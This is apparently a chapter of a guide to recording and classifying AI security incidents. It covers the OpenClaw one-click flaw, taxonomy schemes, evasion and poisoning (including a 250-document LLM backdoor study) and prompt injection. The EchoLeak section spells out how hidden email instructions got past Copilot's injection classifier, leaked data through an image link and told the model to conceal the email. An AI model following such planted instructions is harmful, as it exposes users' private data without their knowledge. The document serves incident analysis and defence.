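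MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw in February and calls the one-click case an "exercise". Parts of its report could still give the impression that someone attacked OpenClaw's users through this flaw. The introduction describes the report's four cases as "critical incidents", and a later passage describes the techniques as "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". The second phrase covers use of the techniques against any AI system, so it is not evidence of an attack on OpenClaw's users.

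Secondary articles that rely on one phrase or the other could easily contradict each other. If an article claims real attacks, the record should name the article and describe its evidence, such as a victim, a piece of malware or a server log. The status should change only when someone with direct knowledge confirms the claim. Until then, the entry might read: "No confirmed exploitation as of May 2026. Public demonstration by 3 February 2026. One outlet reports attacks but identifies no victim." If no article claims real attacks, the entry should omit the last sentence.

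OpenCVE also shows an EPSS score of under 1%. EPSS forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The forecast may help someone decide what to fix first, but it doesn't belong in a field about what has happened.

The completed record is short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Researchers showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw user's computer |
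| Status | Demonstration of a vulnerability |
| Dates | Test: unknown. Fix: 30 January 2026. CVE entry: 1 February 2026 |
| System | OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, Moltbot), versions before 2026.1.29 |
| Attacker's access | No account needed; the user must click a link |
| Aim | Security research |
| Root cause | The control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent it the token |
| Defences | Sandbox and user confirmation; the token allowed an attacker to disable both |
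| Possible effect | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability across the whole computer |
| Actual effect | None known |
| How found | Testing by security researchers |
| Exploitation | No confirmed case as of May 2026; public demonstration by 3 February 2026 |
| Main sources | depthfirst for the attack; Steinberger's advisory for the cause; MITRE for versions and severity |
| Unknown | Number of vulnerable installations; whether anyone used the flaw unnoticed |

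### Turning several reports into one incident

Reports belong to the same incident when they describe the same act against the same target at the same time, not merely when they involve the same product or flaw.

The OpenClaw CVE entry cites a second team, from the security company Ethiack, as well as depthfirst. Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* describes setting up the company's own copy of OpenClaw and running an AI testing tool against it. The tool took about an hour and 40 minutes to find a one-click way to take over the account and run code. Because the CVE entry groups the two reports, they need one entry in a register of vulnerabilities, two in a register of demonstrations, and none in a register of attacks on real victims.

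MITRE recorded its four OpenClaw cases separately, although they fall within ten days of each other, because each involved a different route into the agent. The routes were the one-click flaw, control pages that owners had left open to the internet, a poisoned add-on, and hidden instructions on a web page. The case involving the control pages is hard to label. A researcher found hundreds of exposed pages and obtained credentials for connected applications. If the credentials belonged to strangers who had not agreed to a test, this was a demonstration that also breached confidentiality, much like CodeWall's break-in at McKinsey.

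One publication can also describe several incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online register of attacks in which the attackers used AI, has five entries for February 2024. They come from a joint announcement in which OpenAI and Microsoft revealed that five state-linked hacking groups had used ChatGPT. Five entries are reasonable because the groups ran five separate operations, but the evidence for them is not independent.

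Often, many articles describe a single event. The OECD's monitor groups press reports and shows a reason for counting each one. In the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), the reason given for a Daily Caller article is that Anthropic's model automated 80–90% of the tactical hacking work in a campaign with "confirmed breaches". The story originated with Anthropic, so all the articles count as one source.

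When two reports might describe the same event, linking them is safer than merging them. An editor can easily merge linked records later, but splitting a merged record requires working out which source supported which fact.

### Grading the evidence

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries going back to January 2023.

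| Grade | What it requires | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, with evidence such as the provider's logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that appears to be an LLM's work | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim | 33 |

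The register also counts the independent publishers for each entry. Only 57 entries have two or more. Another 201, or 70% of the total, have only one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 are among the 146 "confirmed" entries, the other 89 lack a second independent publisher.

When a criminal uses a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may be the only one with the logs, so relying on a single publisher is not always a weakness. But outsiders cannot check those logs, and the company may want to look vigilant or make its model seem powerful. "Confirmed" therefore means that someone in a position to know has said the incident happened, which is weaker than independent verification.

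The grade also applies only to the use of AI, not to how serious or successful an attack was. The register gives a grade of "confirmed" to a 2024 attempt to deceive the password-manager company LastPass with a fake of its chief executive's voice, but only "suspected" to a more serious 2025 breach at the Japanese company Kaikatsu Frontier.

It is better to grade each important claim separately than to grade the whole entry. In the OpenClaw case, the flaw is confirmed because the product's maker acknowledged it. The takeover of a whole computer is supported by detailed accounts from the researchers who carried it out, and there is no public evidence that criminals have exploited the flaw. A single grade would mislead readers about at least one of these claims.

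### NIST: what the attacker wanted, and when

Three widely used schemes classify attacks on AI, and each answers a different question. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also known by its number, AI 100-2. They classify an attack by five things:

- the type of system, predictive or generative
- the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens
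- the attacker's goal, meaning the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of the model and how it learned

Attackers aim to violate availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems, another goal is misuse, which includes jailbreaks. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading. Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, an integrity violation in which someone changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Poisoning usually happens earlier, during training.

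OpenClaw's flaw is fairly easy to code on the five criteria. The system was generative and already in use, the attacker wanted private data and control, and the attack required a user's click but no knowledge of the model. Finding an identifier is harder. The closest by name is "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), which NIST lists under privacy. But Vassilev and colleagues describe their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and this attack exploited a carelessly written web page. The record should therefore list NISTAML.039 as the nearest match and mark it as inexact.

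### ATLAS: what the attacker did

MITRE's investigation confirms that the one-click attack is ATLAS case study AML.CS0050 and links it to CVE-2026-25253. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a third-party copy of the case, gives its type as "Exercise" and lists nine steps and nine techniques.

MITRE's investigation lists the techniques for all four OpenClaw cases in one table, without assigning them to particular cases. Three of them clearly match its account of the one-click attack:

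- *User Execution: Malicious Link*, under the tactic Execution
- *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, under Defense Evasion
- *Escape to Host*, under Privilege Escalation

MITRE explains the malicious-link technique in the table as one in which the AI agent opens the link, but in this attack a person opened it in a browser. Copying that explanation into the record would wrongly describe an ordinary web attack as an attack on the model.

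MITRE gives techniques one of three maturity labels. A *feasible* technique has worked in academic research, a *demonstrated* one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and a *realized* one has been used in a real attack. All three techniques above are labeled *demonstrated*. In May, MITRE (2026) announced a filter on the ATLAS website that helps defenders separate emerging threats from mature ones.

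MITRE assigns the level to a technique as a whole, so it may not fit a particular case. MITRE rates the compromise of AI software through its supply chain as "realized", but its own OpenClaw example of such an attack, the poisoned add-on, was a proof of concept. Copying the technique's level into the status field would wrongly record that test as a real attack.

### OWASP: which weakness to fix

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a list of risks for people who build software around language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August 2026. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, gives the order:

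1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply-chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Excessive agency means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. Hidden context is anything the model receives that users are not supposed to see, such as the system prompt. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the software that searches a document store for passages to give the model.

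The order reflects risk rather than the number of incidents. Prompt injection ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

The best entry for OpenClaw's flaw is "no exact match", with excessive agency as a contributing factor, because an agent with fewer permissions would have let the attacker do less. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition of OWASP's list, limits that risk to damaging actions that follow from an LLM's faulty or manipulated output. In this case, an attacker with a stolen token could change settings and give orders directly. Sensitive information disclosure covers the loss of the token only loosely. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which may offer a closer heading.

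| Scheme | Question it answers | Code for the one-click flaw |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | What did the attacker want to violate, at what stage and with what access? | Generative system, in use; privacy and integrity; nearest type NISTAML.039 |
| ATLAS | What steps did the attacker take? | AML.CS0050, exercise; malicious link, changed agent configuration, escape to host |
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Which weakness should the developer fix? | No exact match; excessive agency contributed |

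The most exact label for the flaw is CWE-669, which MITRE's CVE entry assigns to it. This category covers software in general, not just AI, and describes programs that wrongly pass something across a security boundary. A record of an attack on an AI product should have a field for software weakness codes like this one.

### Events that fit several categories, or none

The one-click flaw in OpenClaw is hard to classify with the form that Bieringer and colleagues propose, because it meets two of their definitions. Their main definition of an AI security incident covers attacks that affect an *AI system*, as an attack using this flaw could have. In an appendix, they define a "non AI-security security incident" as one that affects an AI system but not the model inside it, which also fits. A register that adopts their scheme has to decide which definition takes priority, or two editors could file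 the same flaw in different places.

MITRE's fourth OpenClaw case, AML.CS0051, fits several categories. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer placed hidden instructions on a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, its model ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to later prompts, which let the attacker keep sending commands. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which it lists under availability, integrity and privacy. Under OWASP it is prompt injection and arguably also excessive agency, because the agent acted without anyone's approval. Someone counting incidents by category could therefore record this one demonstration as three NIST violations and two OWASP risks.

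The remedy is to count records rather than labels. Each record should have one primary label for the cause, with any others marked as secondary. For the HiddenLayer case, the primary label is indirect prompt injection, because everything else followed from it. If an attacker used the same method to steal a company's files, the primary label would stay the same, and "sensitive information disclosure" would be a secondary label for the effect.

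A smaller problem is that NIST gives model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself, three identifiers: NISTAML.011 under availability, NISTAML.026 under integrity and NISTAML.051 under supply chain. A search for one will miss cases filed under the others. Data poisoning avoids this problem because it has the same identifier wherever it appears.

Neither the NIST scheme nor ATLAS has a suitable category for failures without an attacker. OWASP's excessive agency category does cover an agent that misreads a request and deletes a customer database, because its triggers include a model's own errors.

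## Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from or the documents it retrieves. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these attacks, but there are few confirmed cases.

### How an attacker crosses the decision boundary

A model that sorts inputs into two classes divides all possible inputs into two regions separated by a decision boundary. An attacker starts with an input on the unwanted side, such as an email that a spam filter blocks, and looks for a change that moves it across the boundary without defeating its purpose.

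Suppose a filter adds up points for an email's contents and blocks anything that scores 5 or more.

| Feature | Points each time it appears |
|---|---|
| "prize" | +3 |
| "click" | +2 |
| Link to a newly registered website | +2.5 |
| "agenda" | −1 |
| "meeting" | −1.5 |

A scam email that contains "prize", "click" and one such link scores 3 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.5. To get it delivered, the scammer has to lower the score by more than 2.5 points while keeping the link. Adding "meeting" twice lowers the score to 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, so the filter delivers the email with the offer unchanged.

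An attacker who can see the points table can work this out before sending anything, which is called a white-box attack. The points are the filter's *gradient*, which shows how much the score moves when each feature changes slightly. This filter's gradient is the same for every email, but a neural network's varies from input to input, so the attacker has to calculate it, make a small change and calculate it again.

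In a black-box attack, the scammer can only send emails to a test account and see which arrive. The first email scores 7.5 and is blocked. Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 6.5, and adding "meeting" as well lowers it to 5.0, but both versions are still blocked. A second "meeting" lowers the score to 3.5, and the email gets through. The scammer has evaded the filter in four tries without learning any of its weights. If the filter also revealed its scores, the scammer would know after the second try that "agenda" was helping. Attackers can also build their own imitation of the model, find a change that fools it, and hope the same change fools the real one.

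*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners on what outsiders could access. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, but eight of the eleven black-box attacks the survey compared needed that many. These figures show which attacks are possible and cover only the routes respondents knew about.

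### Evasion by real attackers

ATLAS's most expensive example is a face-recognition fraud against a foreign tax authority. PromptRiskDB, which copies ATLAS's entries, reports that starting in 2018, two people in China set up a shell company, got into a local government's tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients. According to its entry *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, they used a virtual camera app, which feeds a prepared video to a program instead of live footage. The face-recognition system accepted the video as the person they were impersonating.

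The sources disagree about the money. MITRE describes losses of more than $77 million, while the copied entry says that the pair collected $77 million. An unsigned write-up, *Deepfake results in the theft of $77 million*, describes the sum as a cost to a government organisation, although the invoices went to clients. It also places the fraud in Shanghai and names a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, as the source of the report. A careful record would give the amount, attribute it to ATLAS and list the victim of the loss as "unclear". It would also note that the copied entry gives the date as 1 January 2020, two years after the fraud began.

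The case is evasion in the broad sense, since a false input produced a wrong match. But the attackers may not have needed to find any weakness in how the matcher compares faces. If the video showed the right face, the matcher worked correctly, and the fault was that the system accepted whatever the camera software sent. The remedy would then be to verify the camera, and retraining the model might achieve little.

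Evasion of phishing detectors is far more common. Phishing pages imitate a bank or another trusted site to collect passwords, and browsers and security products use machine learning to spot them. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (Abuadbba, 2022) examined 13,000 phishing pages aimed at brands such as Facebook and PayPal to find out how they got past detectors. Some sat on reputable hosting services, which made their addresses look harmless. Some had page code very similar to that of legitimate sites. Others kept the phishing content in a script that ran only in the visitor's browser, or showed it only after the visitor interacted with the page.

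Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes campaigns that show harmless content to security scanners and the malicious page to everyone else, a trick called cloaking. A detector that labels the harmless version safe has classified its input correctly, so cloaking is not evidence that the model erred. A register should file it as evasion of a security system.

It can also be hard to tell whether a phisher had the model in mind. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes phishing pages that differed visibly from the sites they imitated and got past a detector built to catch near-perfect copies. The differences may have been deliberate, but careless copying would have produced them too.

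### Demonstrations of evasion

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had bypassed Cylance's AI malware detector. They had studied the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. When they attached text from the game to malicious programs, the detector classified many of them as safe, even though they still worked. The added text had the same effect as the word "meeting" in the spam example.

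This was a test of a commercial product, and it revealed a real vulnerability. MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the ATLAS collection, lists the test alongside the tax fraud and presents the whole list as evidence that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild".

ATLAS also includes exercises in which testers attacked working services. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team obtained the model and its data, prepared deceptive inputs offline, checked them against the live system, and then used them to get the result it wanted. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how MITRE's own red team changed what the camera captured so that a commercial face-identification service misidentified someone.

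A more recent case resembles the tax fraud, but it was an exercise with no victim. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, ATLAS accepted the case from iProov, whose internal red team used software to replace a phone's live camera feed during a remote identity check.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, questioned whether criminals use the gradient-based methods that fill the research literature. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from gradient calculations. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers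 found tricks that phishers had used for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so outsiders can check this interpretation.

The effort an attack takes is one likely reason. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who values time more than queries might prefer the third-placed team's method.

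Limited access to a deployed system can also make it harder to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as several layers that mix machine learning with other checks. The first layers are designed to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. The system delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked or which layer caught the spam. Many research papers assume a much easier target. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, which Facebook uses mainly in the last layer.

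The real cases above fit the claim, since none of them required a gradient. The phishers hid content or borrowed respectable addresses, and the tax fraudsters used a camera app. Attackers could still optimise their inputs, as Microsoft's red team did in an exercise against a model it held, so the claim describes only attackers' habits.

Two later papers add no evidence that real attackers use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) demonstrated a gradient-based attack on a malware detector in commercial use. It accepts that real attackers might avoid gradients, and suggests that they could make random changes and keep the ones that work best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using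 gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search.

The search could have missed a lot, because a register built from news omits attacks that go unreported, and a doctored file does not show how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The evidence supports a narrower claim than their title: where investigators know how a real attacker evaded a model, the method usually took little effort and needed no gradients.

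### How poisoning works

The spam filter can also illustrate poisoning. Suppose it learns the points for "prize" from its users, who mark emails as spam or not. It takes the share of "prize" emails marked as spam, subtracts one half and multiplies by ten. If users marked 80 out of 100 of these emails as spam, "prize" gets 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 points.

A spammer now opens some accounts, sends them 100 harmless emails containing "prize" and marks them all as "not spam". The share falls to 80 out of 200, or 0.4, and "prize" scores −1. The original scam email, unchanged, now scores −1 + 2 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the filter delivers it, along with every other scammer's email of the same kind. Unlike evasion, which gets one doctored input past a model, poisoning changes how the model treats everyone's inputs.

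Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse in general. Others use it to plant a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests are therefore likely to miss it. An attacker who can edit a model's file directly doesn't need to poison its data, but that attack belongs with software tampering.

Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey suggests that few outsiders can access the finished training data. It was open to the public for 6.6% of respondents and closed to third parties for 71.6%. But about half of those who kept their data closed reported taking some of it from public sources, where a stranger could have altered it first. Of all respondents, 48.1% also took another party's model and trained it further, which could bring in a backdoor. However, 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that the survey considered assumed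 that the attacker could change 10–30% of the training data, which few respondents' practices would allow.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations with users. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

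MITRE's early case list calls this incident "Tay Poisoning", which is only partly right. Users could also tell Tay to repeat what they wrote, and some of its offensive posts were repetitions. In those cases Tay followed a command and may have learned nothing. To show poisoning, an investigator would need offensive replies to people who had not asked for them, and ideally a copy of Tay from before the attack that answered the same messages differently. Either explanation describes a real incident, but they require different repairs.

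### Poisoning an LLM's training text

Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to corrupt some percentage of that text, which implied that larger models were safer because an attacker would need to write more. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

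The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

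Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted each model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and write normally otherwise. They tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

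The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. An earlier experiment assumed the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

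The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

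The experiment is strong evidence that a percentage is the wrong measure of this risk for the models and behaviours tested. It is weak evidence about attacks on commercial products, for several reasons:

- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data. An outsider would have to publish them where a developer collects text and get them past the developer's filters.
- They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.
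- Gibberish is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes an agent steal files, for instance, might need many more examples.
- The trigger has to reach the model. Attackers can type it into their own chats, but to harm someone else they must get it into that person's input.

Getting text into the training data may not be the hardest step. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a widely used open training dataset. That is a far larger share than the 250 documents in the experiment represented, but it describes a possible attack rather than an observed one. A register should record the experiment as a demonstration, with no affected product and no victim.

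### Poisoning what an LLM retrieves

An attacker who can add a page to an LLM's document store can plant a false passage there for a search to find. This poisoning takes effect without training the model, and deleting the passage removes its direct effect. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), NIST's definition of data poisoning covers samples planted in the data a model uses when it answers, as well as in its training data.

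Records should distinguish retrieval poisoning from training poisoning, because they leave different evidence. After retrieval poisoning, an investigator may find the planted passage, the account that added it and a log of the answers that used it. In a training poisoning case, the harmful text may be one document among billions. If a planted passage contains instructions for the model instead of false facts, the better label is indirect prompt injection.

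### How often practitioners meet these attacks

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) reported that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. The researchers asked for descriptions and categorized the replies.

| What respondents described | Replies |
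|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach or improper access to data | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

Only five of the 139 (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself, and even that is a generous count. Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third described job seekers who spammed a system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, staff who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either delayed the work or sabotaged it.

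The survey is small, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so 3.6% is not a reliable rate for the industry. Some respondents may also have missed attacks or preferred not to admit them. The more useful finding is that only about a fifth of the reported "circumventions" were evasion or poisoning, which the researchers learned by asking what had happened.

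In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse later combined earlier and newly collected reports into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practice. The database helps explain how incidents happen but, like the public registers, cannot be used to calculate an incident rate.

Newer surveys are larger and cover different questions. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Of these, 29% reported an attack on their organisation's generative AI infrastructure in the previous year, and 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt. The first figure could include incidents such as a stolen password, and the second mostly concerns prompt injection and jailbreaks. *The Attack Surface*, from the security vendor Darktrace, reports that 34% of respondents named risks to model integrity,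 such as poisoning, among their top concerns, but this measures concern rather than incidents. Neither these figures nor Check Point's 54% can update the count of five in 139.

### Telling an attack from a model error

Models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, so a wrong output is not evidence of an attack. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey described a case that looked like poisoning, in which a single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter. If the respondent's team had looked only at the model's results, it could have wrongly reported an attack.

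Another respondent had watched users submit variations of a comment to learn which ones an abuse filter would block, and then share the results. The sequence of attempts shows intent that no single comment could show. Investigators can look for similar evidence in other cases.

| Suspected attack | Evidence for it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Many slightly different inputs from the same source, ending with one that succeeds | A customer retrying after an error |
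| Evasion | A change with no other purpose, whose removal makes the model judge correctly again | An unusual input unlike the training data |
| Poisoning | Suspect records that trace back to one person or a group of linked accounts | A faulty filter, duplicated data or tired labellers |
| Poisoning | A model retrained without those records no longer makes the error | A change in the data or settings made at the same time |
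| Backdoor | A specific phrase reliably changes the output, and similar phrases do not | An accidental association in the training data |

Most of these checks require the system's owner to have kept the inputs, the model's scores, earlier versions of the model and a record of where each training example came from. The technical checks also cannot establish motive. Retraining can show that certain labels damaged a model, for example, but not whether they came from a saboteur or a tired employee. To establish motive, an investigator needs messages, a confession, a clear benefit or a pattern that carelessness would not produce. Without such evidence, the entry should read "model error, cause unknown", with the suspected attack noted in the comments.

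## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model past the limits its developer set. Researchers have used indirect injection to make office assistants from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI leak private data, but those cases have no known victims. The web contains thousands of injected instructions, most of them crude.

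### Why an LLM cannot reliably separate instructions from data

When an employee asks an office assistant to summarise the week's emails, the software combines the system prompt, the question and the emails into one text, and the model generates its reply from that text one token at a time. If an email tells the assistant to look for passwords, that instruction is part of the same text as the employer's instructions. A developer can put labels around the emails and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the labels are also text, and the training reduces the risk that the model will follow such instructions but doesn't eliminate it.

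Databases do not have this problem if programmers use them properly. SQL injection, the kind of flaw CodeWall used to get into McKinsey's Lilli, works only when a program pastes outside text into a database command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the outside text, such as a customer's name. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name to look up, never as part of the command.

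In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C contrasts the two attacks. One of his examples is a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. The recruiter can't put the CV anywhere in the prompt that guarantees the model will treat it only as data.

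### Who is attacking whom

The three kinds of attack can use the same wording, so the best way to tell them apart is by who wrote the text and whose interests it works against.

| | Who writes the text | Whom it works against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer, whose limits the user evades | A user has a chatbot play a character with no rules |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company that built a product on the model | A customer makes a shop's chatbot reveal its system prompt |
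| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user, or the user's employer | An email makes an assistant leak the recipient's files |

Published descriptions often blur these distinctions. Google explains direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives DAN, a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak based on role-play, as an example of prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found jailbreak-style language in 43% of a collection of instructions planted on web pages. An outsider who borrows a jailbreak's wording is still attacking the user, so the incident should be recorded as indirect injection.

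The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters because they cause different harm. A successful jailbreak bypasses a limit on how the system may be used, but by itself it exposes nobody's data, and the person who typed the prompt can see the result. The victim of an indirect injection may never learn that it happened.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make it leak what it read and reported this to Microsoft. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from public information, without running their own tests.

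The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and only had to send an employee an email. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human reader and not mentioning AI. Copilot would read the email only if its search judged the email relevant to a question, so the researchers made it long and covered several ordinary office topics.

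The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot's search then retrieved part of the email along with the company's own documents and gave both to the model. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information available to the model. According to Ravia, this could be anything in the model's input: the chat so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. The input did not include everything the employee could open, but an attacker could hope that the employee's question would bring in sensitive information.

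Copilot could not send email, so to get the data out, the instructions had the model include an image in its answer and put the stolen text in the image's web address. The browser would fetch the image automatically, and the request would carry the text to the attacker's server. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The browser page also refused images from any site not on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the researchers sent the image request through that service. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

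People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open a link. It still required the victim to use Copilot, and a record should mention this.

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. These changes block the route the researchers used to get data out, but they do not give the model a way to distinguish instructions from document content.

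Nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The second claim is stronger, because incomplete logs could also explain a lack of evidence, but only Microsoft could check either claim.

EchoLeak affected a real product, Microsoft's Copilot, but only researchers are known to have exploited it. It could easily be misfiled as a criminal attack because the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper describes it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind "in a production LLM system". *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

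The official records disagree too. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists it under CWE-77, command injection. A later copy from GCVE (2025) lists the broader CWE-74, which covers failures to neutralise "special elements" in text that another program will process. Neither label fits well, since the instructions in the email were ordinary sentences with no special elements. The GCVE copy also shows that CISA rated exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, although Aim Security had published its attack three days earlier. CISA later rated OpenClaw's flaw one step higher, at "poc". A register that copies the "none" rating would not show that a demonstration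 existed.

### GeminiJack and later cases

Most of the known cases that followed were also demonstrations.

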